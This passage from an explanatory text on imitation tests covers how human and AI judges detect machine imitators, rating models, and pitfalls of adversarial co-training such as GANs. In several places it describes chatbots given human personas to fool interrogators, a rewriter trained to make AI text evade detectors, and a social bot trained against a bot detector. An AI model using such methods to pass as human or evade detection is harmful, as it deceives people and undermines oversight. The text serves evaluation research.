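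Only twelve people judged, so it would be risky to generalise from the size of the difference. The result is still a clear example of judges who lacked the necessary information, because the strangers could not have worked out how the volunteer writes by being more careful.

### Programs as judges

Most of the AI judges in the *Nature Human Behaviour* study were simple classifiers. The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers, such as the ones language models use to represent text, and trained a classifier on labelled examples to separate human answers from machine ones. The table gives the average of accuracy on human answers and accuracy on machine answers, calculated from the figures in the preprint.

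| Task | People | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Captions for images | 57% | 78% |
| Conversations | 57% | 66% |
| Naming objects in an image | 58% | 81% |
| Eye movements over an image | 57% | 80% |

In conversations, the classifier saw only one sentence at a time, while people read the whole exchange. People did better than the classifier in a task about naming the main colour of an image.

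Most people have never learned to read eye movements, and two checks with known answers confirmed this. When the researchers placed a pattern of eye movements over a different image, people were right only half the time. They were right 82% of the time when the "eye movement" was a single random point repeated throughout. Their 57% accuracy in the main test is therefore poor evidence that the machines imitated human gaze well.

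Training explains part of the classifiers' advantage. The caption classifier learned from thousands of examples. Zhang and colleagues retrained the classifiers on only as many examples as people had received in a separate experiment with feedback. People then did better than the classifiers on captions and about as well on conversations, but the classifiers still did better on word associations, objects and eye movements. Classifiers also did worse with an imitator missing from their training examples. Even then, they beat people on captions and word associations, but not on conversations.

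Chatbots can act as judges without special training, but their accuracy varies widely. In the earlier series, GPT-4 was a worse judge than people. On the story answers described earlier, GPT-5 reached a *d'* of 2.09 when Zhao and colleagues asked it to pick the AI's answer and 2.01 when they asked it to pick the human's. People scored 0.77 and 0.27 on the same pairs. A *d'* of 2.0 on that scale means about 84% correct, and GPT-5's true accuracy may have been higher because the scoring correction lowers *d'*.

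Li and colleagues tested nine off-the-shelf AI models on speech, and the models couldn't reliably tell humans from machines. They then trained a model to rate each recording on 18 qualities, such as rhythm and emotional expression, and to use those ratings to decide whether the speaker was human. This specialised judge performed well.

GPT-4o's results as a judge were similarly mixed in the experiment by Russell and colleagues. It identified all 30 of the articles it had written itself, but only 2 of the 30 that o1-Pro wrote with instructions to sound human. The human experts' majority vote identified all 60. Pangram, a commercial detector trained to identify AI-written text, missed only 3 of the 30 o1-Pro articles.

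A study at Université Paris Cité tested chatbots as interrogators. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, it appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*. Seven chatbots each asked a hidden respondent up to ten questions. The respondent was one of 20 volunteers or one of the same seven chatbots. What seems to be the study's preprint, *When machines judge humanness*, lists the seven as versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral, Grok, DeepSeek and Llama. Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives the most complete figures:

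| Respondent | Tests | Judge said "human" |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 140 | 123 (88%) |
| Chatbots with a short instruction to act human | 49 | 46 (94%) |
| Chatbots with a detailed character to play | 49 | 49 (100%) |

The detailed character was a 21-year-old runner who plays jazz trumpet and makes typos. Giving the chatbots this character made their replies about as long as the volunteers', with an average of 39 words compared with 38.

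The interrogators caught a machine in 3 of 98 tests, but most of this 97% fool rate is due to their criterion, since they said "human" in 92% of all the tests. If they had given that answer at random at the same rate, they would have caught only about 8 of the 98 machines. Their *d'* was about −0.7, since they called machines human somewhat more often than they did people. They either couldn't detect the difference or read it the wrong way round, so their verdicts can't show that the imitations were good. Giving the same 98 conversations to Russell and colleagues' experts to read would be much more informative.

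The formats help explain why GPT-5 judged story answers so well and these chatbots did so badly. GPT-5 had to choose between two texts, so it couldn't call them both human. The GPT-5 that wrote the answers also wasn't told to hide what it was. The Paris interrogators met one respondent at a time, and every machine was trying to pass as human. Their models were also older. Qubit dates them to roughly the spring and summer of 2025, so the study doesn't show how well current chatbots would do.

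AI judges are therefore worth adding to a panel, especially classifiers trained on the kind of material being judged. AI programs differ too much to rank as a group above or below people, and each one needs to be tested on samples with known answers, just as a human judge does.

### Rating imitators and judges on one scale

Once several imitators have met several judges, the tester may want to summarise the grid with one number for each participant. A simple model uses the log-odds of a fool rate, which is the logarithm of the fool rate divided by one minus the fool rate:

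log(fool rate / (1 − fool rate)) = imitator's skill − judge's skill.

The log-odds is 0 at a fool rate of 50%, about 1 at 73% and about −1 at 27%. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch used the same model for pupils and exam questions, and chess ratings use a very similar one.

Testing one imitator with one judge can't determine both skills. A fool rate of 27% means only that the judge's rating is 1 higher than the imitator's. Ratings of 1 for the judge and 0 for the imitator predict the same rate as ratings of 101 and 100. The same ambiguity arose with *pa*, but there it involved a product rather than a difference.

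A grid does better because an imitator or judge that appears in two cells provides a link between them. Consider three imitators and two judges, with two of the six pairings missing:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator A | 50% | not tested |
| Imitator B | 27% | 50% |
| Imitator C | not tested | 73% |

With Judge 1, A's log-odds is 1 higher than B's. The judge's skill is the same in both cases and cancels out, so A is 1 better than B. With Judge 2, C is also 1 better than B, so A and C must be equally good, although no judge met both. B's two results also show that Judge 1 is 1 better than Judge 2. For the missing cells, the model predicts that C should fool Judge 1 in 50% of games and A should fool Judge 2 in 73%.

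All of this depends on B having met both judges. Without one of B's results, no imitator would have faced both, and nobody could say whether A or C was better. A tester with too many imitators and judges to try every combination should plan some overlap. The results also need to include both successes and failures. The log-odds of 49 out of 49 is infinite, so the chatbots that played the trumpeter in Paris would get no finite rating from those games.

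Even a connected grid gives only relative ratings, because adding 10 to every imitator's and judge's rating doesn't change any prediction. The tester has to choose one participant as an anchor and fix its rating, for example at zero. The choice of anchor matters when comparing grids from different times, but not within a single grid.

Suppose new chatbots fool new judges in 50% of games this year, as last year's chatbots did with last year's judges. Both sides may be unchanged, or they may have improved equally. The tester can find out by giving last year's chatbot to this year's judges under last year's rules. If its fool rate has dropped from 50% to 12%, its log-odds have fallen from 0 to −2, so the judges have improved by 2 on that scale, and so have the new chatbots. The old chatbot serves as an anchor, which has to stay the same. A stored copy of a program or a set of recorded imitations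 is therefore a better anchor than a group of human imitators, who learn from experience. Ratings across the stages of a program's training rely on the same idea.

The two series by Zhao and colleagues show why people are an imperfect link between AI judges. GPT-4 judged only GPT-4's answers and GPT-5 only GPT-5's, but people judged both. When asked to pick the AI's answer, GPT-4 had a *d'* 0.57 lower than people's, while GPT-5's was 1.32 higher. GPT-5 therefore seems to be a much better judge than GPT-4. But part of its lead might be due to people using the clues less well in the second series. If they had used them as efficiently as in the first, GPT-5 would have led by about 1.2.

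### Where the ratings break down

The rating model cannot represent a perfect imitation. In a three-party test, a perfect imitation would fool even the best possible judge 50% of the time. But in the model, the fool rate approaches zero as the judge's skill increases, which implies that a strong enough judge would almost always catch even an exact copy of a person.

The two-by-two grid at the start shows how much damage this can do. The novices' results imply that A and B are equally skilled, while the experts' results put A 2.2 ahead. If all four cells have the same number of games, the best compromise gives these predictions:

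| | A, observed | A, predicted | B, observed | B, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 50% | 61% | 50% | 39% |
| Experts | 50% | 39% | 10% | 21% |

Every prediction is wrong by 11 points. The model implies that experts can catch A and that novices can tell that B is worse, but neither is true.

The earlier formula, 1 − 2 × fool rate = *p* × *a*, avoids this problem because a perfect imitator has a *p* of zero, which makes the fool rate 50% for any judge. The formula fits the grid exactly if A's *p* and the novices' *a* are both zero and B's *p* times the experts' *a* is 0.8. One value must still be fixed, because doubling every *p* and halving every *a* leaves the products unchanged. A natural choice is to set *a* to 1 for a judge known to catch every slip. The formula can describe a judge who misreads clues and has a fool rate above 50% only if *a* can be negative.

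Both models also assume that every judge would rank the imitators in the same order. This can be roughly true among judges of one kind. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, friends preferred a system with both fine-tuning and look-up to one with fine-tuning alone in 61.4% of comparisons, and fine-tuning alone to look-up alone in 60.8%. Adding the two log-odds predicts that they would prefer the combined system to look-up alone in 71% of comparisons, and the actual figure was 69%. This agreement is less impressive than it looks because the three percentages come from overlapping sets of rankings by the same people. But the strangers' favourite was a system of the kind that did worst with friends, and a single skill rating cannot describe both results.

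Russell and colleagues' unreliable expert tied for first among the five on Claude and came last on o1-Pro. In the *Nature Human Behaviour* study, the chatbot Blenderbot was the hardest for people to detect in conversations and the easiest for the classifier. A tester who reports ratings should therefore also publish the whole grid and compare the observed fool rates with those the ratings predict. Large gaps mean that the judges differ in what they notice as well as in how much they notice.

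### Choosing, training and paying judges

Which judges to use depends on what the result is for. If a website's owners want to know whether their ordinary readers would believe a chatbot, they should use ordinary readers as judges. A tester who wants to claim that an imitation is good needs the strongest judges available, preferably of several kinds. For a chatbot that imitates people in general, these are people who write with chatbots every day, a trained classifier and perhaps a recent language model. For an imitation of one person, they are that person's friends or relatives.

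Self-described experience is useful for recruiting judges, but a tester should confirm it with trials whose answers are known. If 100 people guess on 20 such trials, about two will get 15 or more right. Nearly all of these lucky guessers will score lower on a second set of trials. The trials should include several kinds of imitators, since one of Russell and colleagues' best readers failed completely on another model's articles.

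Combining judges' votes can also produce a stronger judge. Russell and colleagues' five experts were right about 91% of the time on average. If five judges with that accuracy made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right 99% of the time, close to the actual result of 299 out of 300. Voting lowers accuracy when judges share a mistaken belief. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right about 32% of the time.

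Short training has not clearly improved judges' accuracy. Zhang and colleagues gave people a practice round in which they learned after each answer whether they had been right. Accuracy on eye movements rose from 57.5% to 62%, and other tasks showed small improvements, but none of the gains was statistically significant. The experts in Russell and colleagues' study received no training or feedback, but had used chatbots extensively for their own work. A few dozen practice examples may not replace that experience.

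Instruction helps some AI judges and makes others worse. ChatGPT did poorly at identifying the speakers in a conversation when it had no example. After seeing one labelled conversation, it correctly identified 59% of the people and 56% of the machines. Russell and colleagues wrote a guide based on their experts' explanations and gave it to GPT-4o, which then detected 80% of o1-Pro's ordinary articles, up from 57%, but still almost none of the disguised ones. The same guide made the model o1 worse at detecting both kinds.

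Training judges on the imitator under test makes sense if the tester wants to know whether anyone could learn to detect it, provided the judges don't see the test items in advance. If the tester wants to know whether an unprepared person would notice anything, training the judges would make the result misleading.

Pay affects a judge's effort and criterion. A flat fee per verdict rewards people like Ben, who want to finish quickly. Russell and colleagues paid a flat $2 per article but required a written paragraph explaining each verdict, which made it hard to answer without reading. In their baseline study, Wellyanto and colleagues paid only for results. If the judge picked the right person, the judge and the target received $5 each, which gave the target a reason to help the judge. Otherwise, the impersonator received $10. The judges still didn't do reliably better than chance, so money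 doesn't make up for missing information or restrictive rules.

In a two-party test, judges should receive the same payment for correctly identifying a person as for correctly identifying a machine. A judge who earns a bonus only for catching machines can maximise it by calling everyone a machine.

### Judges outside the panel

Even if an imitation fools every judge on a panel, a better judge might still detect it, so the result applies only to judges like those on the panel.

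If judges are chosen at random from a population, a tester can use their results to estimate how many others in it could catch the imitator. Suppose a tester picks 30 judges at random from a website's users, gives each enough games to measure their skill, and finds that none can beat chance. The tester can then be 95% confident that fewer than 9.5% of the users could do so. If the site has a million users, as many as 95,000 might still be able to catch the imitator. With a panel of five, the limit is 45%.

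These limits apply only to the population the judges came from. They don't cover specialists from elsewhere, people who will spend the next year talking to the chatbot, or a classifier that nobody has built yet. In the *Nature Human Behaviour* study, judges who read finished conversations were right only 57% of the time, but judges in a live version, who could question a person and GPT-3.5 themselves, were right every time. The comparison isn't exact, because the finished conversations also included other machines and differences in typing speed may have helped the live judges. Still, adding more readers could not have shown how well judges would do if they could ask questions.

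To be certain that every judge will fail, a tester needs a reason other than the judges' results. For example, no judge can do better than chance if the "chatbot" secretly forwards messages from a person chosen in the same way as the human respondents, and the software handles both sets of messages alike.

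## Why training imitator and judge together hides progress

In most of the tests described so far, the judge had no part in making the imitator. In co-training, the imitator and a discriminator train against each other. This makes a 50% fool rate even harder to interpret, because both keep changing.

### The training loop

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the best-known form of co-training, the generative adversarial network (GAN). They compared its two programs to counterfeiters and police. The generator turns random numbers into imitations, such as images. The discriminator receives one item at a time and gives it a number *D* between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the item is genuine. Each round of training has three steps:

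1. Take a batch of genuine items and have the generator produce the same number of imitations.
2. Adjust the discriminator slightly, so that *D* rises for the genuine items and falls for the imitations.
3. Generate new imitations and adjust the generator slightly, so that the discriminator gives them a higher *D*.

A programmer can repeat the first two steps several times before the third. Goodfellow and colleagues did them once per round, the cheapest option.

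Both adjustments use the same quantity:

*V* = average of log *D* over genuine items + average of log(1 − *D*) over imitations.

The discriminator's adjustments raise *V* and the generator's lower it. If the genuine source produces a certain item with probability *p* and the generator produces it with probability *q*, that item contributes *p* log *D* + *q* log(1 − *D*) to the total. (This *p* is unrelated to the share of slips in the earlier formula.) The contribution is largest when

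*D* = *p* / (*p* + *q*).

A discriminator that gives every item this value is the best possible judge. It produces

*V* = −log 4 + 2 × JSD,

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of how far two distributions differ. With natural logarithms, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to log 2, or about 0.693, for distributions with nothing in common. When the generator matches the genuine source exactly, *p* equals *q* for every item, *D* is always 1/2, and *V* is −log 4, or about −1.386.

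Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches this point if both programs have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its best possible state in every round, and the updates change the generator's probabilities directly. In practice, training adjusts a network's parameters instead. Goodfellow and colleagues also didn't train the discriminator fully in each round, because that would take too much computing and the discriminator would fit a limited set of examples too closely.

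### A score that sets only a minimum

Any discriminator other than the best one produces a lower *V*, so the score from training gives only a minimum for the distance between the distributions:

JSD ≥ (*V* + log 4) / 2.

This resembles the earlier rule that a judge's error rate sets a minimum for the total variation distance. The table shows how loose the limit can be in the typo example, where 30% of human messages and none of the imitator's contain a typo. Each of the three discriminators makes the best use of the typos it recognises.

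| Discriminator | *V* | Minimum JSD |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises every typo | −1.152 | 0.117 |
| Recognises half of all typos | −1.276 | 0.055 |
| Recognises no typos | −1.386 | 0 |

The actual JSD is 0.117 in every row. The middle row's *V* of −1.276 comes from a mediocre discriminator, but a better imitator, with typos in about 5.6% of its messages, would produce the same value against a discriminator that recognises every typo. If *V* falls during training, the generator may have moved closer to the genuine source, or the discriminator may have failed to adapt to changes in the generator.

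### Turing Learning

The same loop exists in evolutionary computing, where programs improve through random variation and selection. Li, Gauci and Groß (2016), in *Turing learning*, applied it to recordings of robots' movements to work out the rules the robots follow. They had published the basic idea in 2013, independently of the work on GANs.

In one experiment, ten simulated robots gathered into a cluster. Each robot had a sensor that detected whether another robot was straight ahead. The robot's rule consisted of four numbers, the speeds of its left and right wheels with and without another robot in view. An imitator was a guess at these four numbers, and it controlled an eleventh robot in the group. The judges were small neural networks that received a robot's forward speed and turning rate for ten seconds, then labelled the robot genuine or imitated.

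Each of 30 runs had 100 imitators and 100 judges and lasted 1,000 generations. An imitator's score was the share of judges it fooled. A judge's score was the average of its accuracy on genuine robots and its accuracy on imitators. High scorers were more likely to survive and produce slightly altered copies of themselves.

Since the researchers knew the real wheel speeds, they could check the imitators without relying on the judges. The average errors of the 30 top-scoring imitators in the last generation were 0.01, 0.01, 0.07 and 0.06, on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers then used each imitator to control swarms of 50 robots. All the swarms gathered, and none was significantly tighter or looser than swarms of the original robots.

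The imitators had therefore become very good. But a researcher studying an animal swarm wouldn't know the true rule, and couldn't use the fool rate in training instead.

### Three histories with the same fool rate

Suppose a chatbot and a discriminator train against each other in three-party games, each on one of ten subjects. The chatbot talks about some subjects exactly as people do and makes slips on the rest. It learned the first group because the discriminator used to catch its slips on them, and the discriminator can't recognise slips on any other subjects. The discriminator now never sees a slip it can recognise, so it guesses, and the fool rate is 50%.

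Over several months, the discriminator might learn to recognise slips on new subjects, and the chatbot might then learn to avoid them. Alternatively, neither might change, or both might get worse. Both might get worse because a discriminator that adjusts to current imitations may stop recognising slips that the chatbot no longer makes, and the chatbot can then start making them again without penalty. The fool rate is the same in all three cases if it is measured each time the chatbot has finished adapting.

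| | Subjects the chatbot has mastered | Fool rate in training | Fool rate with an outside judge who catches every slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both improve | 2, later 8 | 50% throughout | 10%, later 40% |
| Neither changes | 5 | 50% throughout | 25% throughout |
| Both get worse | 8, later 2 | 50% throughout | 40%, later 10% |

In terms of the earlier rating model, the two sides' ratings stay equal in all three histories.

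Biologists call a similar situation the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Predators that become faster over many generations don't catch more prey if the prey become faster too. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) conclude in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* that graphs of such relative scores over time are "effectively meaningless". An observer can't tell from these graphs whether the two sides are progressing, cycling or drifting at random.

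### What co-training adds to the problem

A fixed judge at least allows comparisons between imitators. If Monday's chatbot fools the judge in 20% of games and Friday's fools the same judge in 30%, Friday's is better at fooling that judge. But in co-training, the judge also changes between Monday and Friday. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) points out that even the ranking of several competitors can change drastically as their opponents drift, so a version that training discards this week might have won last week.

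Co-training also selects imitators that exploit the blind spots of one particular judge. Suppose a developer has 1,000 versions of a chatbot, all poor. The discriminator detects 990 of them every time. The other ten can be told from a human only by the two spaces they put after each full stop, which the discriminator doesn't detect, so each has a fool rate of 50%. For a version picked at random, a 50% fool rate would be strong evidence of quality, because a perfect version would certainly score 50% and a poor one would have only a 1% chance of doing so, giving a likelihood ratio of 100. But training keeps the versions that score best, so any poor version it keeps also has a fool rate of 50%. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the score is no evidence of quality.

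The judge learns only from the weaknesses of its current opponents. Li, Gauci and Groß tested their judges on genuine robots and on 14,641 imitators spread evenly over the possible wheel speeds. The accuracy of the judge with the highest training score rose for about five generations, then dropped and fluctuated between 62% and 80%. The imitators in training had quickly become very similar, so a judge could score well by specialising in them.

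Detectors of machine-written text can specialise in the same way. *MASH* (2026) reports that retraining a detector on texts from one rewriting program made it much better at detecting that program's output but less accurate on texts the program had not rewritten. The people who kept using length as a clue with GPT-5 had a similar problem, because they had learned from an earlier imitator.

*Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) is a recent example of co-training with text. A rewriter changes machine-generated passages to make a detector classify them as human writing, and the detector trains on the results. The rewriter may use any publicly available language model. It receives the detector's label after each rewrite and can use earlier rewrites and their labels to produce more deceptive ones.

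The detector starts with only a small set of labelled human and machine texts. During training, the rewriter also rewrites human texts, and the detector learns to label the rewritten versions as machine-generated. Because the detector has no large outside collection to learn from, it learns about disguised text only from this one rewriter. Training against disguised texts is a sensible way to make the detector more robust, but a constant success rate for the rewriter during training would fit any of the three histories.

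### Losing the training signal

Each side can learn only while the other is a close enough match. Early in GAN training, the imitations are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with high confidence. In the usual design, a logistic function converts the discriminator's raw score into *D*, a value between 0 and 1, and the generator is trained to lower log(1 − *D*). A small rise in the raw score changes log(1 − *D*) by −*D* times that rise, so for an imitation with a *D* of 0.001, the signal to the generator is only a thousandth of the change in the raw score. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested training the generator to raise log *D* instead, for which the factor is 1 − *D*, or 0.999.

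That change doesn't prevent every breakdown. In 2017, Li and colleagues trained a dialogue generator using the discriminator's estimate of how likely a reply was to be human as the reward. They updated the discriminator five times for each generator update. When the generator learned only from these rewards, its training became unstable after a few hours, even though it had already learned to predict replies in film subtitles.

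Li and colleagues explain that the generator sometimes got worse by chance, and the discriminator then caught nearly everything it produced. The low rewards showed that its replies were bad but gave no example of a good one, and the generator was very unlikely to find one by trying replies at random. The researchers solved this by also training the generator directly on human replies.

Cartlidge and Bullock describe the corresponding failure in evolutionary computing, called disengagement. If every judge catches every imitator, all the imitators have a fool rate of zero, so selection can't favour the better ones. The imitators may then drift at random.

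A tester can easily see that something is wrong when the fool rate is zero, but the problem is harder to notice when the discriminator gives every item a *D* of 1/2. *V* is then −log 4, just as it would be if the generator were perfect. The generator also gets no signal, because changing an imitation doesn't affect *D*. The score stops moving, and a developer could easily mistake this for successful training.

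### Going round in cycles

Suppose people write half their messages formally and half informally, and a chatbot writes all of its messages formally. The discriminator learns to label formal messages as machine-made. The chatbot then switches to informal messages and has a fool rate of 100% until the discriminator learns the opposite rule. Then the chatbot switches back. If both sides take equally long to adapt, the fool rate averages 50%. But the total variation distance between the chatbot's messages and people's is 0.5 whichever style the chatbot is using, and the chatbot never learns to mix the styles as people do.

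Cartlidge and Bullock produced cycles like this in rock–paper–scissors. They evolved two populations of 20 players for 256 generations. Each player had its own probabilities of choosing rock, paper or scissors and played every member of the other population. The best strategy is to choose each move a third of the time. But when one population favoured paper, selection in the other favoured scissors, which then gave rock an advantage in the first. In the run they present, a full cycle took about 40 generations. Selection favoured the players that did best against their current opponents, but nothing ensured that later players would beat much earlier ones.

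*Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) studied this with three simple games played with numbers. Watson and Pollack attributed cycling to intransitive superiority, where A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. A population can then appear to improve at every step and still return to where it started. They also distinguished a player's perceived performance from its performance on an outside measure, and found that the difference can itself cause oscillation.

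In the mid-1990s, Cliff and Miller evolved pursuers and evaders and looked for cycles by testing the best individual of each generation against earlier opponents. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 published charts of such tests. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular tartan pattern. In their own simulations, irregular cycling and random drift could each produce this pattern, so the ten charts don't show how common cycling is.

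Simione and Nolfi (2019) nevertheless describe cycling as the most common outcome of competitive co-evolution up to that time. They distinguish progress against current, past and new opponents, and write that no experiment had yet shown long-term progress against new ones. The eight encouraging charts don't contradict this, because they compare individuals only with current and past opponents.

### Settling into mediocrity

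Both sides can also stop improving while genuine and imitated material still differ greatly, which researchers call a mediocre stable state. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) cites a 1998 study by Ficici and Pollack for the difficulty of avoiding this. In that study, they evolved programs that generate strings of symbols against programs that try to predict them.

Such a state can arise when a judge must combine two features to detect the remaining difference. Suppose people write informally about their weekends and formally about work, with equal numbers of each kind of message. A chatbot covers the two subjects equally often but chooses its style at random. A discriminator that considers only style or only subject is right half the time. One that considered both together would be right 75% of the time.

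If training changes the discriminator in small steps, it may never find two changes that improve its score only when made together. The chatbot then receives no reward for matching its style to its subject, and the fool rate stays at 50%, as it would with a perfect imitation.

### Imitators with too little variety

Goodfellow and colleagues warned of another failure, "the Helvetica scenario", in which a generator that trains for too long without an update to the discriminator may produce the same output from many different random numbers. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that training the discriminator more is sometimes not enough to solve this problem.

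They considered an imitator that takes *m* genuine items at random and only ever reproduces those. For discriminators with *k* parameters, they showed that if *m* is at least roughly proportional to

*k* log(*k*/ε) / ε²,

then with high probability none of these discriminators can separate the imitator from the genuine source by more than ε. The required *m* doesn't depend on how many different items the genuine source can produce.

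A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose there are *N* possible judges, each of which always gives the same verdict on the same message. For any one judge, the share of messages it calls human should be about the same in a large random sample of *m* genuine messages as among all genuine messages. The probability that the two shares differ by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2*m*ε²). The probability that this happens for at least one judge is at most 2*N* exp(−2*m*ε²).

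With a million judges and an ε of five percentage points, about 3,800 messages keep that probability below 1%. A chatbot that sends only those 3,800 messages would then keep all million judges at or below 52.5% accuracy. With a billion judges, about 5,200 messages would be enough.

If people can send many millions of different messages, a judge with a list of the chatbot's 3,800 could identify it almost every time. But the million judges probably don't include one with this list, because the calculation treats them as fixed before anyone draws the sample. Extra training examples wouldn't change this. They only help a developer choose the best of the million, and even that judge is right at most 52.5% of the time. This makes the result stronger than the earlier example of an imitator that repeats one sentence, because that example relied on a judge who didn't know the imitator's habits.

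A neural network's parameters can vary continuously, so there are infinitely many possible discriminators. Arora and colleagues therefore assume that a small change in the parameters changes the output only by a limited amount, so a finite set of networks can approximate all the others. They also assume that the training objective stays within fixed limits, which requires a slight change to the logarithms in *V*, and that the discriminator receives one item at a time.

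The theorem proves that such imitators exist, but it doesn't show that training will produce them. Arora and colleagues say that a follow-up by Arora and Zhang confirmed the lack of variety in practice. The theorem's guarantee is also weaker for large discriminators. For a discriminator with a million 16-bit parameters, the simplified calculation requires about 2.2 billion different items, so it doesn't guarantee that a generator with only a few dozen images could fool that discriminator.

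Arora and colleagues also proved that, for any genuine distribution, a combination of enough generators can keep every discriminator of a given size close to guessing. The proof requires generators that can each produce any single item. Training can therefore end with a fool rate of 50% even if the imitation is poor. The researchers suggest the same may apply to people. If the brain's visual system works like a network of moderate size, images could look realistic to humans even if the generator hasn't learned the true distribution.

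Giving the discriminator unlimited capacity creates the opposite problem, because it could memorise the training examples and treat everything else as an imitation. Arora and colleagues show that the Jensen-Shannon divergence between a continuous distribution and a finite sample from it is log 2, the maximum, so even a perfect generator would look completely wrong if judged against the training examples alone.

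*On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) analyses this conflict. A set of discriminators can detect every difference if weighted sums of its members can approximate any bounded continuous function. But the set must also be small enough that results on the training examples hold for new ones. The paper argues that several GAN methods already meet both conditions. However, the ability to detect a difference guarantees only that the measured distance is above zero, and it can be very small even when the gap in variety is large.

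### The case for co-training

A fixed judge also has weaknesses, which an imitator can learn to exploit. Li, Gauci and Groß mention a 2015 experiment in which Nguyen and colleagues evolved images against a trained classifier. The classifier could label a random-looking image as a guitar with high confidence, and since it never changed, it couldn't learn from the mistake. A judge trained together with the imitator has a chance to adapt.

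Fixed numerical measures can fail too. Li, Gauci and Groß also tried to infer the robots' rule by minimising the squared differences between the imitator's speeds and theirs. They proved that the rule with the smallest error was not the robots' actual rule. In a simpler case, suppose a robot unpredictably turns left half the time and right half the time. An imitator that drives straight ahead has a smaller average squared error than one that turns at random in the same way, but a discriminator could easily catch it because it never turns.

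Co-training can also produce strong judges. When Li, Gauci and Groß tested every judge on the full range of imitators, the best judge's accuracy rose almost steadily over the generations to above 95%, even though a judge got credit for an imitator only if it labeled it correctly in all ten trials. The populations therefore contained much better judges than the ones with the highest training scores.

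Co-training has also produced good imitators. Goodfellow and colleagues scored their GAN by estimating how probable new, genuine images were according to its generator, with higher scores being better. It scored 225 for handwritten digits, while the best of three other methods scored 214. For faces it scored 2,057, below the best alternative's 2,110. They cautioned that such estimates vary considerably and work poorly for complex data. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes a later system that produced varied, high-resolution images, and reports that the system didn't create compelling images without its adversarial component.

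Evolutionary computing also had an early success. In *Coevolutionary Learning*, Juillé and Pollack (1998) evolved rules for cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to their neighbours' states. They reported a very significant improvement over the best known results.

All these researchers could recognise progress because they had a comparison that stayed fixed during training. Li, Gauci and Groß had the robots' real wheel speeds, Goodfellow and colleagues had images the generator had never seen, and Juillé and Pollack had earlier results on the same problem.

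## Measuring an imitator that was trained against its judge

Human conversation has no counterpart to the robots' wheel speeds, so a developer who has trained a chatbot and a discriminator together can't look up how close the chatbot has come to human conversation and needs other fixed comparisons. The one that takes the least work is to test the discriminator. The others use new judges, saved versions of both sides, separate training runs, and measurements that don't rely on a judge's verdict.

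### Known-answer tasks for the trained judge

Li and colleagues warned in 2017 that low accuracy might come from a poor judge, and they designed four tasks to measure how good a judge is. In each task, the judge must separate two sets of dialogues, and the researchers know in advance how a perfect judge would score. The score is one minus the judge's accuracy.

| What the judge has to separate | Perfect judge's score |
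|---|---|
| Human dialogues from other human dialogues | 0.5 |
| Machine dialogues from other machine dialogues | 0.5 |
| Human dialogues from random utterances strung together | 0 |
| Human dialogues from copies in which the next line replaces the real reply | 0 |

The evaluator reliability error is the average distance between a judge's four scores and the perfect ones. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 every time, which is correct for the first two tasks and wrong by 0.5 for the others, so its evaluator reliability error is 0.25. The useful range is therefore narrow. Li and colleagues tested four judges, all separate from the discriminator that trained their generator:

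| Judge | Evaluator reliability error | Highest possible average error on the last two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 0.25 | 50% |
| Uses only which words occur | 0.232 | 46% |
| Simple neural network | 0.209 | 42% |
| Neural network that reads sentence by sentence | 0.193 | 39% |
| Combination of several kinds of evidence | 0.152 | 30% |

The last column assumes that all of a judge's deviation came from the last two tasks. The word-based judge did barely better than guessing, perhaps because random utterances contain much the same words as real conversation. Even the most reliable judge may have been wrong almost a third of the time in cases where a perfect judge would make no mistakes. A developer should report the four scores separately, alongside the score for guessing.

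A judge with a high reliability error can still detect an imitator. Li and colleagues used the sentence-by-sentence network for their main results, and it correctly distinguished the co-trained generator's dialogues from people's 90% of the time. By the earlier formula, the total variation distance between the two kinds of dialogue was at least 0.8.

The judge had more trouble with a generator that wasn't co-trained and chose words at random in proportion to their probability. It was right only 63% of the time, although the replies were sometimes irrelevant or ungrammatical. Li and colleagues then had the judge distinguish each generator's replies from randomly chosen human ones. It was right 95% of the time with the co-trained generator but only 68% with the other. The judge apparently gave too little weight to whether a reply fitted the conversation, which the last two known-answer tasks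 require it to assess.

These tasks don't show whether people would agree with the judge. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, Kannan and Vinyals (2017) kept the system that suggested short replies in Google's Inbox email app fixed and trained a new discriminator on a separate set of emails. The discriminator was right 62.5% of the time. It detected two known weaknesses, the lengths of the replies and the overuse of stock phrases such as "Thank you". But it relied so heavily on length that it favoured long replies even when they were incoherent. Kannan and Vinyals had no evidence that a system that fooled the discriminator more often would get better ratings from people.

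People and discriminators have agreed in some later comparisons. Li and colleagues showed people replies from their co-trained generator and from an older system. People preferred the co-trained generator's reply in 62% of cases and the older system's in 18%, but they were judging which reply was better, not which was more human.

*Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework* (2025) reports a test in which five people labelled 300 tweets as human or bot. They labelled as human 62.0% of the tweets from EvoBot, a language model trained against a bot detector, and 48.1% of those from an ordinary Llama 2 model. EvoBot was also harder for the detector to catch. This matches the people's ranking, but with only two imitators, a judge that ranked them at random would match it half the time.

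### New judges for a frozen imitator

A discriminator that does well on known-answer tasks may still have blind spots that its own imitator has learned to exploit. The developer can look for them by freezing the imitator and training new judges from scratch. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the method in five steps:

1. Collect equal numbers of genuine and imitated items and label them.
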